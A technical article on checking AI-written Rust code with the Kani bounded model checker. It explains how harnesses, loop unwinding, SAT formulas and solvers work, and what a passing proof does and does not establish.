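# Checking AI-written Rust code with bounded model checkers such as Kani: what the proofs establish and where they stop scaling

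## Why AI-written Rust still needs checking

Bounded model checking is an automatic method for proving that a program has some property, such as never crashing. A checker turns the program and the property into one logic formula and searches for an input that breaks the property. If no such input exists, the property holds for every execution up to a fixed number of loop steps, called the bound. Kani is an open-source bounded model checker for Rust, a programming language for software that has to be both fast and reliable, such as operating systems and cryptography. AI systems now write a growing share of new code, including Rust code, which tools such as Kani can check.

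### What the Rust compiler guarantees

Rust's compiler rejects programs that break its rules on memory. The main rule is ownership: each value has one owner at a time, and the program frees the value's memory when that owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the reference can't outlive the value or be used to change it while something else is reading it.

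```rust
let a = vec![1, 2, 3];
let b = a;               // the list now belongs to b
println!("{:?}", a);     // compile error: a no longer holds the list
```

In C, both names would still point at the same memory, and freeing it through one would leave the other invalid. Ownership also rules out data races, where two threads access the same memory at once and at least one writes to it. The software consultancy MLabs points out in *Rust for AI-assisted development* that if an AI model shares a mutable counter between threads without a lock, the Rust compiler rejects the code, whereas C++ and Go compilers accept it.

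### What the compiler leaves open

*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the tool's developers, lists three kinds of property that the compiler cannot prove: that unsafe operations are correct, that the program will not panic, and that it computes the right result.

Some jobs need operations whose safety the compiler has no way to check, such as following a raw pointer (a bare memory address) or calling a C library. Rust permits them inside a block that the programmer marks `unsafe`, and there the programmer takes over the responsibility. Suppose `numbers` is a list of integers:

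```rust
let p = &numbers[0] as *const i32;   // raw address of the first element
drop(numbers);                       // frees the list's memory
let x = unsafe { *p };               // compiles, and reads freed memory
```

The last line is undefined behaviour, an operation after which Rust doesn't guarantee what the program will do. The program may crash, return garbage, open a security hole or appear to work for years. Le Blanc and Lam, in *Surveying the Rust Verification Landscape*, know of no formal proof that safe Rust (the language without `unsafe`) is free of undefined behaviour, but they cite a study of 186 publicly reported Rust vulnerabilities in which the undefined behaviour always came from unsafe code. That narrows the search a good deal but doesn't make the problem rare. Another study they cite found that over half of the Rust packages it surveyed depended on unsafe code.

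A programmer, human or AI, can also cause undefined behaviour without writing `unsafe`. Many Rust packages wrap a C or C++ library in functions that look safe, but if the wrapper has mistakes, safe code that calls it can trigger undefined behaviour. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, used AI agents to audit 16 widely used wrappers, including those for OpenSSL and SQLite, plus three packages that use them. The agents found 213 undefined-behaviour bugs at a median cost of under $50 per audit.

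A panic is a controlled run-time failure. Rust halts at the faulty operation instead of carrying on with bad data.

```rust
fn average(total: u32, count: u32) -> u32 {
    total / count            // panics when count is 0
}
```

A panic is much better than undefined behaviour, but a server that halts whenever someone sends it an empty list lets any stranger cause an outage. An audit of Rust packages posted to Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, had 63 findings with a working demonstration, including panics. Its author commented that "Rust removes many memory-safety bugs, but not security bugs". By default, integer overflow, where a result is too large for its type, causes a panic in a development build, but in a release build the number silently wraps round. Rust does not class that as undefined behaviour, though Le Blanc and Lam remark that it is probably unintended.

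That leaves code which runs without complaint and gives the wrong answer.

```rust
fn larger(a: u32, b: u32) -> u32 {
    if a < b { a } else { b }        // returns the smaller one
}
```

The compiler cannot detect the mistake, because only the function's name indicates what it should return. Detecting it requires a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. Here, the specification is that the result must be at least `a`, at least `b`, and equal to one of the two. Without the last condition, which is easy to forget, a function that always returned the largest possible number would pass. Code that meets such a specification is functionally correct.

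All three kinds of fault turned up in one large AI-written codebase in 2026. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, owned by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines from Zig into Rust. One piece of the new code gave a C library the address of an object to close later, but Rust freed the object immediately, so the library would have used freed memory. The code compiled, but a second instance of Claude, told to assume that the code was wrong, caught the fault before the code was added to the codebase.

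Other faults got through. Text in a certain encoding with an odd number of bytes made the program panic, where the Zig version had ignored the stray byte. A call that registered a file for live reloading sat inside a `debug_assert!`, a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the call was removed too and reloading broke in some projects. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in code that had passed Bun's whole test suite of more than a million assertions on every platform. About 4% of the Rust code is inside unsafe blocks. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated count from a week after the merge, found 13,365 of these blocks, and the first step of its repair plan was to fix functions that were declared safe but weren't.

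### Testing against proof

A million assertions can miss 19 faults because a test suite of any size covers only the inputs that somebody wrote down. Fuzzing covers more by generating huge numbers of inputs, running the program on each and recording the crashes. Bun's fuzzers have run its parsers 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes. Even so, fuzzing usually tries only a sample of the possible inputs. A hundred billion runs would be enough to try every 32-bit number 23 times, but a function with two 64-bit arguments has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38.

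The same limit applies to *Miri*, the Rust project's tool for running a program's tests and detecting undefined behaviour as it happens. Its developers warn that it cannot ensure soundness, the guarantee that no safe caller can trigger undefined behaviour.

The tutorial in Kani's *Getting started* has a small example of the difference. A function named `estimate_size` takes a 32-bit number and panics for exactly one value out of about 4.3 billion. A test with 10,000 random inputs passes, which is no surprise, since its chance of hitting the bad value is about 1 in 430,000. The check in Kani looks like this:

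```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn never_panics() {
    let x: u32 = kani::any();    // stands for every 32-bit number
    estimate_size(x);
}
```

This is a proof harness, a short function like a unit test that calls the code under check with values standing for all possible inputs. `kani::any()` supplies such a placeholder, called a symbolic value. Kani builds a formula that is true exactly when some `x` leads to a panic, and passes it to a solver, a program that finds values making a logic formula true or shows that none exist. In the tutorial, the solver takes about a millisecond to find a counterexample, a concrete input that makes the check fail, in this case 1023. Once someone has fixed the function, a passing run is a mathematical proof that no 32-bit number makes it panic.

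The proof covers only Kani's built-in checks, such as the one for panics. The harness doesn't define a correct estimate, so `estimate_size` could return a wrong one for every input and still pass. To verify anything beyond the built-in checks, someone has to write a specification.

### More code than people can read

All of this applies to human-written code too, but AI increases the amount of code to check. Anthropic told the US securities regulator that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). An AI company is an extreme case, but Amplifying's *Rust Coding Agents*, an index still in preview, found signs of an AI agent on 22.2% of pull requests (proposed changes) to public Rust projects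 on GitHub in May 2026. The true share is presumably higher, since some agents work under the developer's name and leave no public trace.

At its peak, the Bun translation produced about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added just over a million lines after 11 days. Reading it at one line per second would take 280 hours. Sumner read parts of it himself and otherwise relied on the tests and on AI reviewers.

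It is harder to say whether AI-written code has more defects than human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked pull requests from five AI agents and from people between December 2024 and July 2025. Developers reverted 11.5% of the human changes within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of changes from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% from Devin. The revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent changes with 2,275 merged human changes in Python projects, and found that the agents' changes were about as likely, or less likely, to introduce bugs.

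By contrast, CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-assisted pull requests as in others, with 75% more logic and correctness errors, according to IT Brief New Zealand. CodeRabbit sells code review and sampled only 470 pull requests, against Kraishan's 37,623, so the larger studies probably deserve more weight. But people choose which tasks to give an agent, and if they hand over the easy ones, equal defect rates would make agents look better than they are.

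Good measurements for Rust are scarcer. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected failed solutions to programming-contest problems from seven models in four languages. Rust had the most of both kinds of failure counted: 23,416 programs did not compile, and 11,038 compiled but failed while running, compared with 5,605 in C++. The compiler caught the first kind before the programs could run. Some of the run-time failures may also come from Rust's safety checks, because Rust panics on an out-of-range index where C++ can read the wrong memory and continue. The models were also small or old by late 2026 (GPT-4.1-mini was one of the larger ones) and could not use tools, so the counts are a poor guide to what current agents produce. The types of mistake are more informative. Generated code often left out basic input validation, which is the sort of omission that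 a check over all inputs exposes.

The case for checking AI-written code holds even if AI makes no more mistakes than human programmers. If the number of defects per line stays the same and each engineer is responsible for 45 times as much code, each is also responsible for 45 times as many defects. Kraishan concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck, and a tool that can settle some questions without a human reader reduces the load on reviewers.

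### Between tests and full proof

Full mathematical proof is one of the most demanding ways to check code. Someone writes an argument that the code meets its specification for all inputs and any number of loop steps, and a program checks the argument. Tools such as Verus do this for Rust. Delmas and colleagues attribute their limited uptake to the proof engineering they require, which few people outside specialist teams can do. Bounded model checking takes much less work, because a harness is about as hard to write as a test and the solver does the proof automatically. But if a loop can run for longer than the bound, the proof doesn't cover the longer runs. Even so, in the industrial Rust projects that Delmas and colleagues examined, Kani found eleven bugs that testing and fuzzing had missed.

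Model checking began in the early 1980s as a way to explore every state a system could reach, but the number of states soon proved a problem because it grows explosively. In 1999 Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu proposed bounded model checking, which uses a solver to check whether anything can go wrong within a given number of steps. If nothing can, the number is raised and the check repeated. Hardware designers adopted the idea first. In 2004 Clarke, Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda presented CBMC, which applied it to C programs. Amazon Web Services made CBMC part of routine development on its C code, and its engineers then built Kani, which translates Rust into a form that CBMC can check. Kani now runs on every code change to Firecracker, the Rust program that manages the virtual machines behind Amazon's Lambda service.

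## From a Rust function to a logic formula

Kani translates Rust into a language that CBMC can read. CBMC then turns the translated program into a formula, and a separate solver looks for a solution to the formula. A function that adds up three numbers is small enough to follow through every stage by hand.

```rust
fn sum3(v: [u8; 3]) -> u8 {
    let mut total: u8 = 0;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < 3 {
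        total += v[i];
        i += 1;
    }
    total
}
```

A `u8` is a whole number from 0 to 255, so three of them can add up to more than a `u8` can hold. The compiler accepts the function anyway. This harness checks it:

```rust
#[cfg(kani)]             // ordinary builds skip this function
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(4)]       // the unwinding bound
fn check_sum3() {
    let a: u8 = kani::any();
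    let b: u8 = kani::any();
    let c: u8 = kani::any();
    sum3([a, b, c]);
}
```

The harness has no assertion, because Kani looks for overflow by default.

A symbolic value such as `a` differs from a random one. Kani's tutorial illustrates this with a function that takes an arbitrary integer and returns the first of three ratings for 0, the second for 1, and the third for every other number. With random integers, the function would return the third rating almost every time. Kani considers all three ratings possible, regardless of how many integers lead to each.

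`kani::any()` produces only values that are legal for their type, so a symbolic `NonZeroU32` is never 0. It has no built-in support for variable-length lists such as `Vec`, because they would need a maximum size and `kani::any()` takes no arguments. The harness has to build a list of limited length instead.

### From Rust to a GOTO program

The command `cargo kani` starts kani-driver, which runs the other tools in turn, beginning with kani-compiler. Delmas and colleagues built kani-compiler from the ordinary Rust compiler by replacing its last stage. The earlier stages still parse the source, check the types and make a separate copy of each generic function for each type the program uses it with. They produce the mid-level intermediate representation, or MIR, a simplified form of the program that breaks every expression into small steps but keeps the Rust types.

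In a normal build, the compiler would now hand the program to LLVM, a toolkit that compilers for many languages use to produce machine code. Kani instead works out which functions the harness can reach, adds its safety checks to the MIR, and translates the result into a GOTO program. This is CBMC's own C-like format, in which jumps take the place of loops. Leaving out some detail, `sum3` becomes:

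```
     total = 0
     i = 0
1:   IF i >= 3 GOTO 2
     ASSERT i < 3                    // index is inside the array
     ASSERT total + v[i] <= 255      // no overflow
     total = total + v[i]
     ASSERT i + 1 fits in a usize    // no overflow
     i = i + 1
     GOTO 1
2:   RETURN total
```

The programmer wrote none of these assertions. Kani processes one harness at a time and includes the code of every function the harness calls, so a short harness can produce a large program. For example, a harness in Kani's tutorial that creates one `Vec` and reads one element from it has 351 checks, largely because of the standard library code that implements `Vec`.

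Some other Rust verifiers, such as SMACK, read the LLVM code. In *Verifying Dynamic Trait Objects in Rust*, VanHattum, Schwartz-Narbonne and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that LLVM code has fewer kinds of instruction, which makes it easier to define exactly what each one does, and that one checker can serve Rust, C and C++. They chose MIR for Kani because the later stages lose information. An operation that is undefined behaviour in Rust may have a definite result at a lower level, in which case a checker working at that level can't detect the fault. Delmas and colleagues add that LLVM code drops some of Rust's rules about legal values, such as the rule that a `bool` must be 0 or 1.

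The type information also makes some checks much faster. Rust code can choose at run time which version of a function to call, based on an object's type. CBMC replaces such a call with a chain of `if` statements, one for each possible target. If it matches functions only by their parameter and return types, the chain can have hundreds of entries, especially for the functions that clean up an object, since these types are the same for all of them. With MIR, Kani can narrow the list to the types that the program actually uses in this way.

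VanHattum and colleagues measured the effect on Firecracker. In a check of its serial port, the number of candidates for each call fell from eight to one, but the run became only 5% faster. In a check of the code that parses disk requests, the narrowing turned an intractable run into one that finished in 16 minutes. They had to switch off the pointer checks for this second run because those checks were raising false alarms, so it did not fully prove memory safety.

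### Unwinding the loop

CBMC now executes the GOTO program symbolically. It goes through the statements in order, as a computer would, but it carries expressions such as `a + b` where a computer would carry numbers. The formula it is building has no way to express repetition, so CBMC replaces the loop with copies of its body, each inside an `if`. CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* shows the same construction for C. With a bound of 4, `sum3` becomes:

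```rust
if i < 3 {
    total += v[i]; i += 1;                  // copy 1
    if i < 3 {
        total += v[i]; i += 1;              // copy 2
        if i < 3 {
            total += v[i]; i += 1;          // copy 3
            if i < 3 {
                total += v[i]; i += 1;      // copy 4
                assert!(false);             // unwinding assertion
            }
        }
    }
}
```

The last line is the unwinding assertion, which fails if any execution can reach it. None can here, because `i` is 3 after the third copy, so the fourth `if` condition is false. The four copies therefore cover every possible execution of the loop.

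The loop makes three passes but needs a bound of 4, because the fourth copy contains the final test of the condition, which ends the loop. With a bound of 3, the unwinding assertion would come at the end of the third copy, and every execution would reach it. Kani's *Attributes* page shows this with a loop over a three-element list. With a bound of 3, the unwinding assertion fails and Kani marks the other 186 of the 187 checks as undetermined. With a bound of 4, every check passes.

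Without the unwinding assertion, a bound that is too low can hide bugs. VanHattum and colleagues report that CBMC, by default, stopped following an execution when it reached the bound, so a check could pass despite a bug in a later iteration. The 2023 paper *CBMC* describes using the tool on loops without a limit as bug hunting only, where it can find bugs but a clean result isn't a proof. Kani turns the assertions on, so a check cannot pass if a loop might run beyond its bound.

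According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), the C verifier CPAchecker returns "true" only if it has fully unrolled every loop, and "unknown" if it has found no fault but the loops could continue. Kani prints "FAILED" in the second case. If the unwinding assertion is the only check that failed, this means the bound was too low to tell whether the code has a bug, not that Kani found one.

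When an unwinding assertion fails, there may still be a real bug in a later iteration of the loop. Kani's tutorial has a function that should clear the first part of a buffer but writes one element too many on its last pass. For a buffer of ten elements and a bound of 1, Kani reports only the failed unwinding assertion. When the user raises the bound to 11, that assertion passes and Kani reports the write outside the buffer.

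For `sum3`, the `#[kani::unwind(4)]` line is optional. CBMC tracks values it can compute in advance, including `i` as it goes from 0 to 3, so it stops unwinding on its own. If the number of passes depends on the input, CBMC may unwind forever unless the user sets a bound.

### The equations and the question for the solver

The unwound program still isn't a set of equations. In the program, `total` holds one value after another, whereas in an equation a variable has a single value. CBMC therefore gives the variable a new name at every assignment, a form known as static single assignment. It writes these names in its own notation, so that a loop counter `i` turns up as `i!0@1#3` and then `i!0@1#4` in the output that the CBMC training page *What is loop unwinding?* reproduces. Below, `t0` to `t3` are the successive values of `total`, and `i0` to `i3` those of `i`:

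```
t0 = 0                                i0 = 0
g1 = (i0 < 3)
g1 → t1 = (t0 + a) mod 256            g1 → i1 = i0 + 1
g2 = g1 and (i1 < 3)
g2 → t2 = (t1 + b) mod 256            g2 → i2 = i1 + 1
g3 = g2 and (i2 < 3)
g3 → t3 = (t2 + c) mod 256            g3 → i3 = i2 + 1
g4 = g3 and (i3 < 3)
```

The arrow means "if … then". Each `g` is a guard, which is true if execution enters that copy of the loop body. The formula uses "mod 256" because 8-bit addition keeps only the lowest eight bits, so 256 becomes 0. The body of the fourth copy is missing because `i3` is 3, which makes `g4` false.

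The checks become conditions on the same variables:

```
c1:   g1 → t0 + a ≤ 255
c2:   g2 → t1 + b ≤ 255
c3:   g3 → t2 + c ≤ 255
c4:   not g4                          // unwinding assertion
```

(The checks on the index and on `i + 1` always hold here, and are left out.) The formula for the solver joins the equations to the statement that at least one check fails:

```
all the equations   and   (not c1  or  not c2  or  not c3  or  not c4)
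```

For any program, Delmas and colleagues write this as

```
ψ_k  =  SSA(P_k)  ∧  (¬φ_1 ∨ ¬φ_2 ∨ … ∨ ¬φ_n)
```

where P_k is the program with its loops unwound to bound k, SSA(P_k) is its set of equations, and φ_1 to φ_n are all its checks. Those are the assertions in the harness and the code, the safety checks that Kani and CBMC add, and the unwinding assertions.

The formula requires at least one check to fail because a solver looks for one set of values that makes a formula true. If the formula required all the checks to hold, a solution would only be one input that works, which is no more than a test provides. With the checks negated, finding no solution amounts to a proof that none of them can fail.

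### A solution: the sum overflows

Since `i` is known throughout, `g1`, `g2` and `g3` are true and `g4` is false. What remains of the formula is:

```
t1 = a
t2 = (a + b) mod 256
and   (a > 255   or   a + b > 255   or   t2 + c > 255)
```

One solution is a = 200, b = 56, c = 0. The second addition gives 256, which is above 255, so c2 fails. Kani reports the failure as "attempt to add with overflow", with the file and line number of `total += v[i]`.

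In all, 13,948,160 of the 16,777,216 possible triples overflow, about 83%, so a few random tests would have caught this bug too.

Kani can turn the counterexample into an ordinary Rust test, a feature named concrete playback. With the option `--concrete-playback=print`, it prints something like this:

```rust
#[test]
fn kani_concrete_playback_check_sum3() {
    let concrete_vals: Vec<Vec<u8>> = vec![
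        vec![200],
        vec![56],
        vec![0],
    ];
    kani::concrete_playback_run(concrete_vals, check_sum3);
}
```

The test runs the same harness, but each `kani::any()` now returns the next value on the list. It panics at the faulty line, and the programmer can step through it in a debugger. Long counterexamples have been a difficulty from the start. Clarke, Kroening and Lerda's *A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs* describes a graphical interface to CBMC for stepping through them.

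A counterexample can include strange values that have nothing to do with the bug. Kani's *Internship Projects 2022* (2022), the post that introduced playback, checks whether a stretched rectangle is always larger than the original. The solver returned 0, 301,283,365,829,122 and 36,573, but only the zero matters. Playback is also less useful for undefined behaviour. Kani's changelog records that playback now produces tests for those failures too, but such a test may finish without a visible error because an ordinary run doesn't detect undefined behaviour.

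### No solution: the sum fits

One repair is to keep the total in a `u16`, which holds numbers up to 65,535:

```rust
fn sum3(v: [u8; 3]) -> u16 {
    let mut total: u16 = 0;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < 3 {
        total += v[i] as u16;
        i += 1;
    }
    total
}
```

The harness stays the same. The formula is now:

```
t1 = a
t2 = (t1 + b) mod 65536
t3 = (t2 + c) mod 65536
and   (a > 65535   or   t1 + b > 65535   or   t2 + c > 65535)
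```

The inputs are still at most 255 each, so the running total is at most 255, then 510, then 765. None of the three alternatives in the last line can be true, so the formula has no solution. Kani reports success for all 16,777,216 combinations of inputs without running the function on any of them.

CBMC represents each number as a row of true-or-false variables, one per bit, and each addition as rules for adding and carrying, column by column. A `u8` widened to 16 bits has zeros in its upper eight columns. If both numbers have a zero in a column, the addition can't carry a 1 out of that column, even if a 1 was carried into it. Each of the three additions has such a column well before the sixteenth, so none of them can overflow. The solver can prove this from the zeros alone, without choosing a value for `a`, `b` or `c`.

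A computer could also run `sum3` on all 16.8 million inputs quickly. But if the function added three 32-bit numbers into a 64-bit total, there would be 2^96 inputs, far too many to run, while the argument about carrying would be just as short. Other formulas are much harder. Delmas and colleagues ran one check, on a greatest common divisor function, that did not finish within an hour.

Another repair is to leave the total as a `u8` and restrict the inputs, by adding a line to the harness before the call:

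```rust
kani::assume(a <= 85 && b <= 85 && c <= 85);
```

In the formula, an assumption is one more condition that a solution has to meet. This one excludes (200, 56, 0) and every other triple that overflows, since 3 × 85 is 255. The check passes, but it covers only 636,056 inputs, about 4% of the total. Every caller of `sum3` has to respect the limit, and Kani doesn't check that they do. If an assumption rules out every input, the check passes without testing anything.

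### Choosing a solver

Kani's default solver is CaDiCaL. Delmas and colleagues name MiniSat as the default, but Kani's changelog records a switch to CaDiCaL in August 2023, because it was faster on most of the team's benchmarks, and Kani's documentation lists CaDiCaL too. Users can also select MiniSat, Kissat or another solver installed on their machine, separately for each harness:

```rust
#[kani::solver(kissat)]
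```

These are all SAT solvers, which work only with true-or-false variables. Version 0.65.0 added support for three SMT solvers, Z3, cvc5 and Bitwuzla, according to Kani's *Releases* page. SMT solvers can handle arithmetic and statements such as "for every x" without first breaking them down into bits. Users have to install the SMT solvers separately from Kani.

The choice of SAT solver can greatly affect how long a check takes. Kani's *Turbocharging Rust Code Verification* (2023) compared three solvers on the harnesses of s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of the QUIC network protocol. One check took 1,460 seconds with MiniSat, 6.8 with CaDiCaL and 5.5 with Kissat. Picking the fastest solver for each harness reduced the total time from 2 hours and 20 minutes to 15 minutes. Among harnesses that took more than ten seconds, Kissat was fastest on 47% and CaDiCaL on 24%, while MiniSat was fastest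 on those that finished within seconds. There seems to be no reliable way to know in advance which solver will be fastest, and the Kani team advises trying several.

### Success, failure and no answer

Kani gives a result for each check, and the harness passes only if none of them fails or stays undetermined.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Success | No input that the harness allows makes the check fail. |
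| Failure | At least one input that the harness allows makes the check fail. |
| Unreachable | No execution gets to the line with the check. |
| Undetermined | Kani could not decide, for example because the bound was too low or the code uses a feature that Kani doesn't support. |
| No result | The run hit a time limit or ran out of memory. |

A check can fail because of the harness rather than a bug in the function. In a later version of `estimate_size`, Kani's tutorial adds an assertion that the input is below 4,096, because callers should never pass a larger value. The old harness then fails, since it still allows every 32-bit number. Adding `kani::assume(x < 4096)` to the harness fixes this without changing the function.

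If the solver times out, the user still doesn't know whether a counterexample exists. The user can try another solver, allow more time, or make the problem smaller, for instance by checking lists of up to five elements instead of ten. If the smaller check passes, it proves the property only for lists of up to five elements.

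## What a passing check establishes

A passing harness proves only the properties whose checks are in the formula. These properties fall into three levels: the absence of certain kinds of undefined behaviour, the absence of panics, and functional correctness. Kani checks the first two in every harness without annotation. For functional correctness, the user has to write assertions about the result.

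### Undefined behaviour

Kani's tutorial has a function that reads one element of a list and is meant to wrap large indexes back into range. One version uses an unsafe read:

```rust
fn get_wrapped(i: usize, a: &[u32]) -> u32 {
    if a.len() == 0 { return 0; }
    unsafe { *a.get_unchecked(i % a.len() + 1) }
}
```

`get_unchecked` reads memory without checking the index against the length. The remainder `i % a.len()` is always a valid index, but adding 1 can push it past the end. A test with random inputs still passes because reading just past the end of a list often doesn't crash. Kani reports "dereference failure: pointer outside object bounds". In the tutorial's counterexample, the list has 2,464 elements and `i` is 2,463, so the function reads at index 2,464, one past the last element.

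CBMC represents a pointer as the number of a memory object plus a position inside that object. Whenever the program follows a pointer, CBMC checks that the object still exists and that the position lies within it. According to the *Soundness* page of Kani's documentation, the default checks catch null pointers, pointers to freed memory, pointers outside their object, and misaligned pointers, whose address doesn't suit the type they point to. Kani also reports memory that the program allocates and never frees, although Rust doesn't class such leaks as undefined behaviour.

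Heavily used code has had faults of this kind. Kani (2022) examines a 2018 vulnerability in `VecDeque`, the standard library's double-ended queue, where a particular use of its functions led to memory accesses outside the queue's buffer. The post shows how Kani finds the fault and discusses how to gain confidence in the repair.

Kani leaves two deeper checks off by default because, as Delmas and colleagues explain, they slow the solver down. One detects reads of uninitialised memory. When this check is off, Kani treats such memory as holding a symbolic value, so code that depends on the contents may still fail another check.

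The other enforces validity invariants, the rules about which values a type can ever hold. A `bool` is always 0 or 1, for example, and a `char` is always a legal Unicode value. The compiler relies on these rules when it optimises, so merely producing an illegal value is undefined behaviour:

```rust
let b: bool = unsafe { std::mem::transmute(2u8) };   // treats the byte 2 as a bool
```

Kani reports a line like this only if the user adds the option `-Z valid-value-checks`. In their text, Delmas and colleagues count invalid enum values among the faults Kani finds automatically, but their table of checks and Kani's documentation both list this check as optional.

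### Panics

The default checks also cover the common causes of a panic, including overflow, division by zero, an out-of-range index, and calling `unwrap()` on an empty result. A harness for the `average` function shown earlier needs only two symbolic numbers and a call, and Kani will return a counterexample with `count` equal to 0. One repair is to change the type:

```rust
fn average(total: u32, count: NonZeroU32) -> u32 {
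    total / count
}
```

The harness now passes, and the compiler stops any caller from passing a plain `u32` that might be zero.

Kani reports overflow even though a release build would wrap the result without panicking. A programmer who wants wrapping can write `a.wrapping_add(b)` instead of `a + b`, which makes the intent explicit and stops the report.

Kani also checks assertions already in the code, such as the one that limits `estimate_size` to inputs below 4,096, so a harness with no assertions of its own can still prove a property specific to the program.

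Users can also specify that a harness should panic by adding `#[kani::should_panic]`. Kani's documentation gives the example of a harness that initialises a device twice, which is not allowed. A harness with this attribute passes if Kani finds at least one panic and no other kind of failure. With symbolic inputs, a pass therefore doesn't show that every input panics, and the panic Kani finds may not be the one the programmer had in mind.

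### Functional correctness

A user can fully specify a function like `larger` with assertions about its result. A full specification is harder to write for a calendar or a network protocol, so users often instead state a relation that correct code has to satisfy.

A common one is that decoding an encoded value returns the original. Kani's documentation applies this to a toy encryption scheme, shown here with shorter names:

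```rust
fn any_key<T: kani::Arbitrary>() -> T { kani::any() }

#[kani::proof]
#[kani::stub(rand::random, any_key)]
fn decrypt_reverses_encrypt() {
    let data: u32 = kani::any();
    let key: u32 = rand::random();
    let encrypted = data ^ key;          // flip the bits selected by the key
    assert!(encrypted ^ key == data);    // flip them back
}
```

Kani could not handle the random number generator, so the harness replaces it with a stub, a stand-in used only during the check. Because the stub returns a symbolic value, the proof covers every key the generator might produce. The proof doesn't show that the encryption hides anything. The assertion would still hold if `encrypted` were just a copy of `data` and decryption just copied it again.

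Algebraic laws are another source of assertions. For a type that represents a length of time, `a + b` should equal `b + a`, adding zero should change nothing, and `a - a` should be zero. Some familiar laws don't hold on a computer. Rust's `saturating_add` stops at the largest or smallest value of a type, and for 8-bit signed numbers the largest is 127. With this addition, (100 + 100) + (−100) is 27, but 100 + (100 + (−100)) is 100. A harness that asserts the grouping doesn't matter will fail, and the programmer has to decide whether the code or the expectation is wrong.

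Users can also compare the code with a simpler version of itself. Finding the midpoint of two numbers as `(low + high) / 2` overflows when they are large, so programmers often write it differently:

```rust
fn midpoint(low: u32, high: u32) -> u32 {
    low + (high - low) / 2
}

#[kani::proof]
fn matches_simple_version() {
    let low: u32 = kani::any();
    let high: u32 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(low <= high);
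    let simple = (low as u64 + high as u64) / 2;
    assert!(midpoint(low, high) as u64 == simple);
}
```

The simple version uses 64-bit numbers, where the sum always fits. Without the assumption, Kani reports that `high - low` can go below zero, which an unsigned number can't represent. With the assumption, the check passes and the two versions agree on every pair the harness allows. They could still share a mistake, though that is less likely when they compute the answer in different ways.

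The last common form is consistency between two operations. Rust programs expect `a == b` to be true exactly when comparing `a` with `b` for sorting gives "equal":

```rust
assert!((a == b) == (a.cmp(&b) == Ordering::Equal));
```

Suppose a type for letters ignores case when testing equality but not when sorting. Sorting the list a, B, A puts it in the order A, B, a. Rust's `dedup` removes only neighbouring duplicates, so it would keep both A and a, even though they compare as equal. Delmas and colleagues found a mismatch between equality and ordering in Hifitime, a time library.

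### False alarms from impossible values

Validity invariants are built into the language. Programmers also have rules of their own, known as safety invariants, which the rest of the code relies on but the type system doesn't enforce. Cook, Delmas and colleagues, in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, give the example of `Duration`, which stores a length of time as seconds and nanoseconds. The nanoseconds must stay below one billion, since a billion of them make another second. In simplified form:

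```rust
struct Duration {
    secs: u64,
    nanos: u32,               // must stay below 1_000_000_000
}

fn to_next_second(d: &Duration) -> u32 {
    1_000_000_000 - d.nanos
}
```

A `u32` can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. If a harness builds a symbolic `Duration` from two unrestricted fields, about 77% of the possible `nanos` values break the rule that `nanos` must be below one billion. Kani will then report that the subtraction can overflow, for instance when `nanos` is three billion. The counterexample is correct for the harness, but it is a false alarm for the program because no properly built `Duration` contains such a value.

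The user can remove the alarm by stating the rule. Cook and colleagues added an `Invariant` trait to their copy of the standard library for this purpose. It lets each type define a function, `is_safe()`, that returns true when the value obeys the type's rules:

```rust
impl Invariant for Duration {
    fn is_safe(&self) -> bool { self.nanos < 1_000_000_000 }
}
```

The harness can then assume `d.is_safe()` before calling `to_next_second`, and the check passes. But the proof now relies on every function that creates or changes a `Duration` to keep `is_safe()` true. Separate harnesses can check those functions by asserting `is_safe()` on their results.

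A passing check establishes more when it makes no assumptions about the function's arguments. Cook and colleagues point out that an unsafe function that passes for all legal values of its argument types can't trigger the kinds of undefined behaviour that Kani detects, however anyone calls it. If the check fails, the function may have a bug, or it may depend on a condition that its callers are supposed to meet. A person or another tool has to find out which.

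Some false alarms come from Kani's own approximations. When Kani matches a call to possible functions by signature alone, it includes functions that the program would never call there. According to its documentation, Kani also lets sine and cosine return almost any value between −1 and 1, whatever the input. These approximations allow more behaviour than the real program has, so they can cause false alarms but don't hide real failures.

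### What a pass leaves out

Kani doesn't check Rust's pointer-aliasing rules, which restrict how a program may use several pointers to the same memory. Delmas and colleagues call violations of these rules the primary class of undefined behaviour in unsafe Rust. Here is a small one:

```rust
let mut x = 1;
let p = &mut x as *mut i32;
let r = unsafe { &*p };      // x must not change while r is in use
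unsafe { *p = 2; }           // but this changes it
let y = *r;                  // undefined behaviour
```

The compiler may assume that `r` still refers to a 1 and optimise accordingly. Kani's pointer checks pass because both pointers point to a live object of the right size. Kani can detect an aliasing violation only if its consequences also break some other check. According to the official Rust reference, the exact aliasing rules aren't settled, so they are hard for any tool to enforce. Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows are two proposed sets of rules.

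Threads are also out of scope. Safe Rust prevents data races, but threads can still interfere with each other in ways that the compiler accepts:

```rust
let n = counter.load(Ordering::SeqCst);
counter.store(n + 1, Ordering::SeqCst);
```

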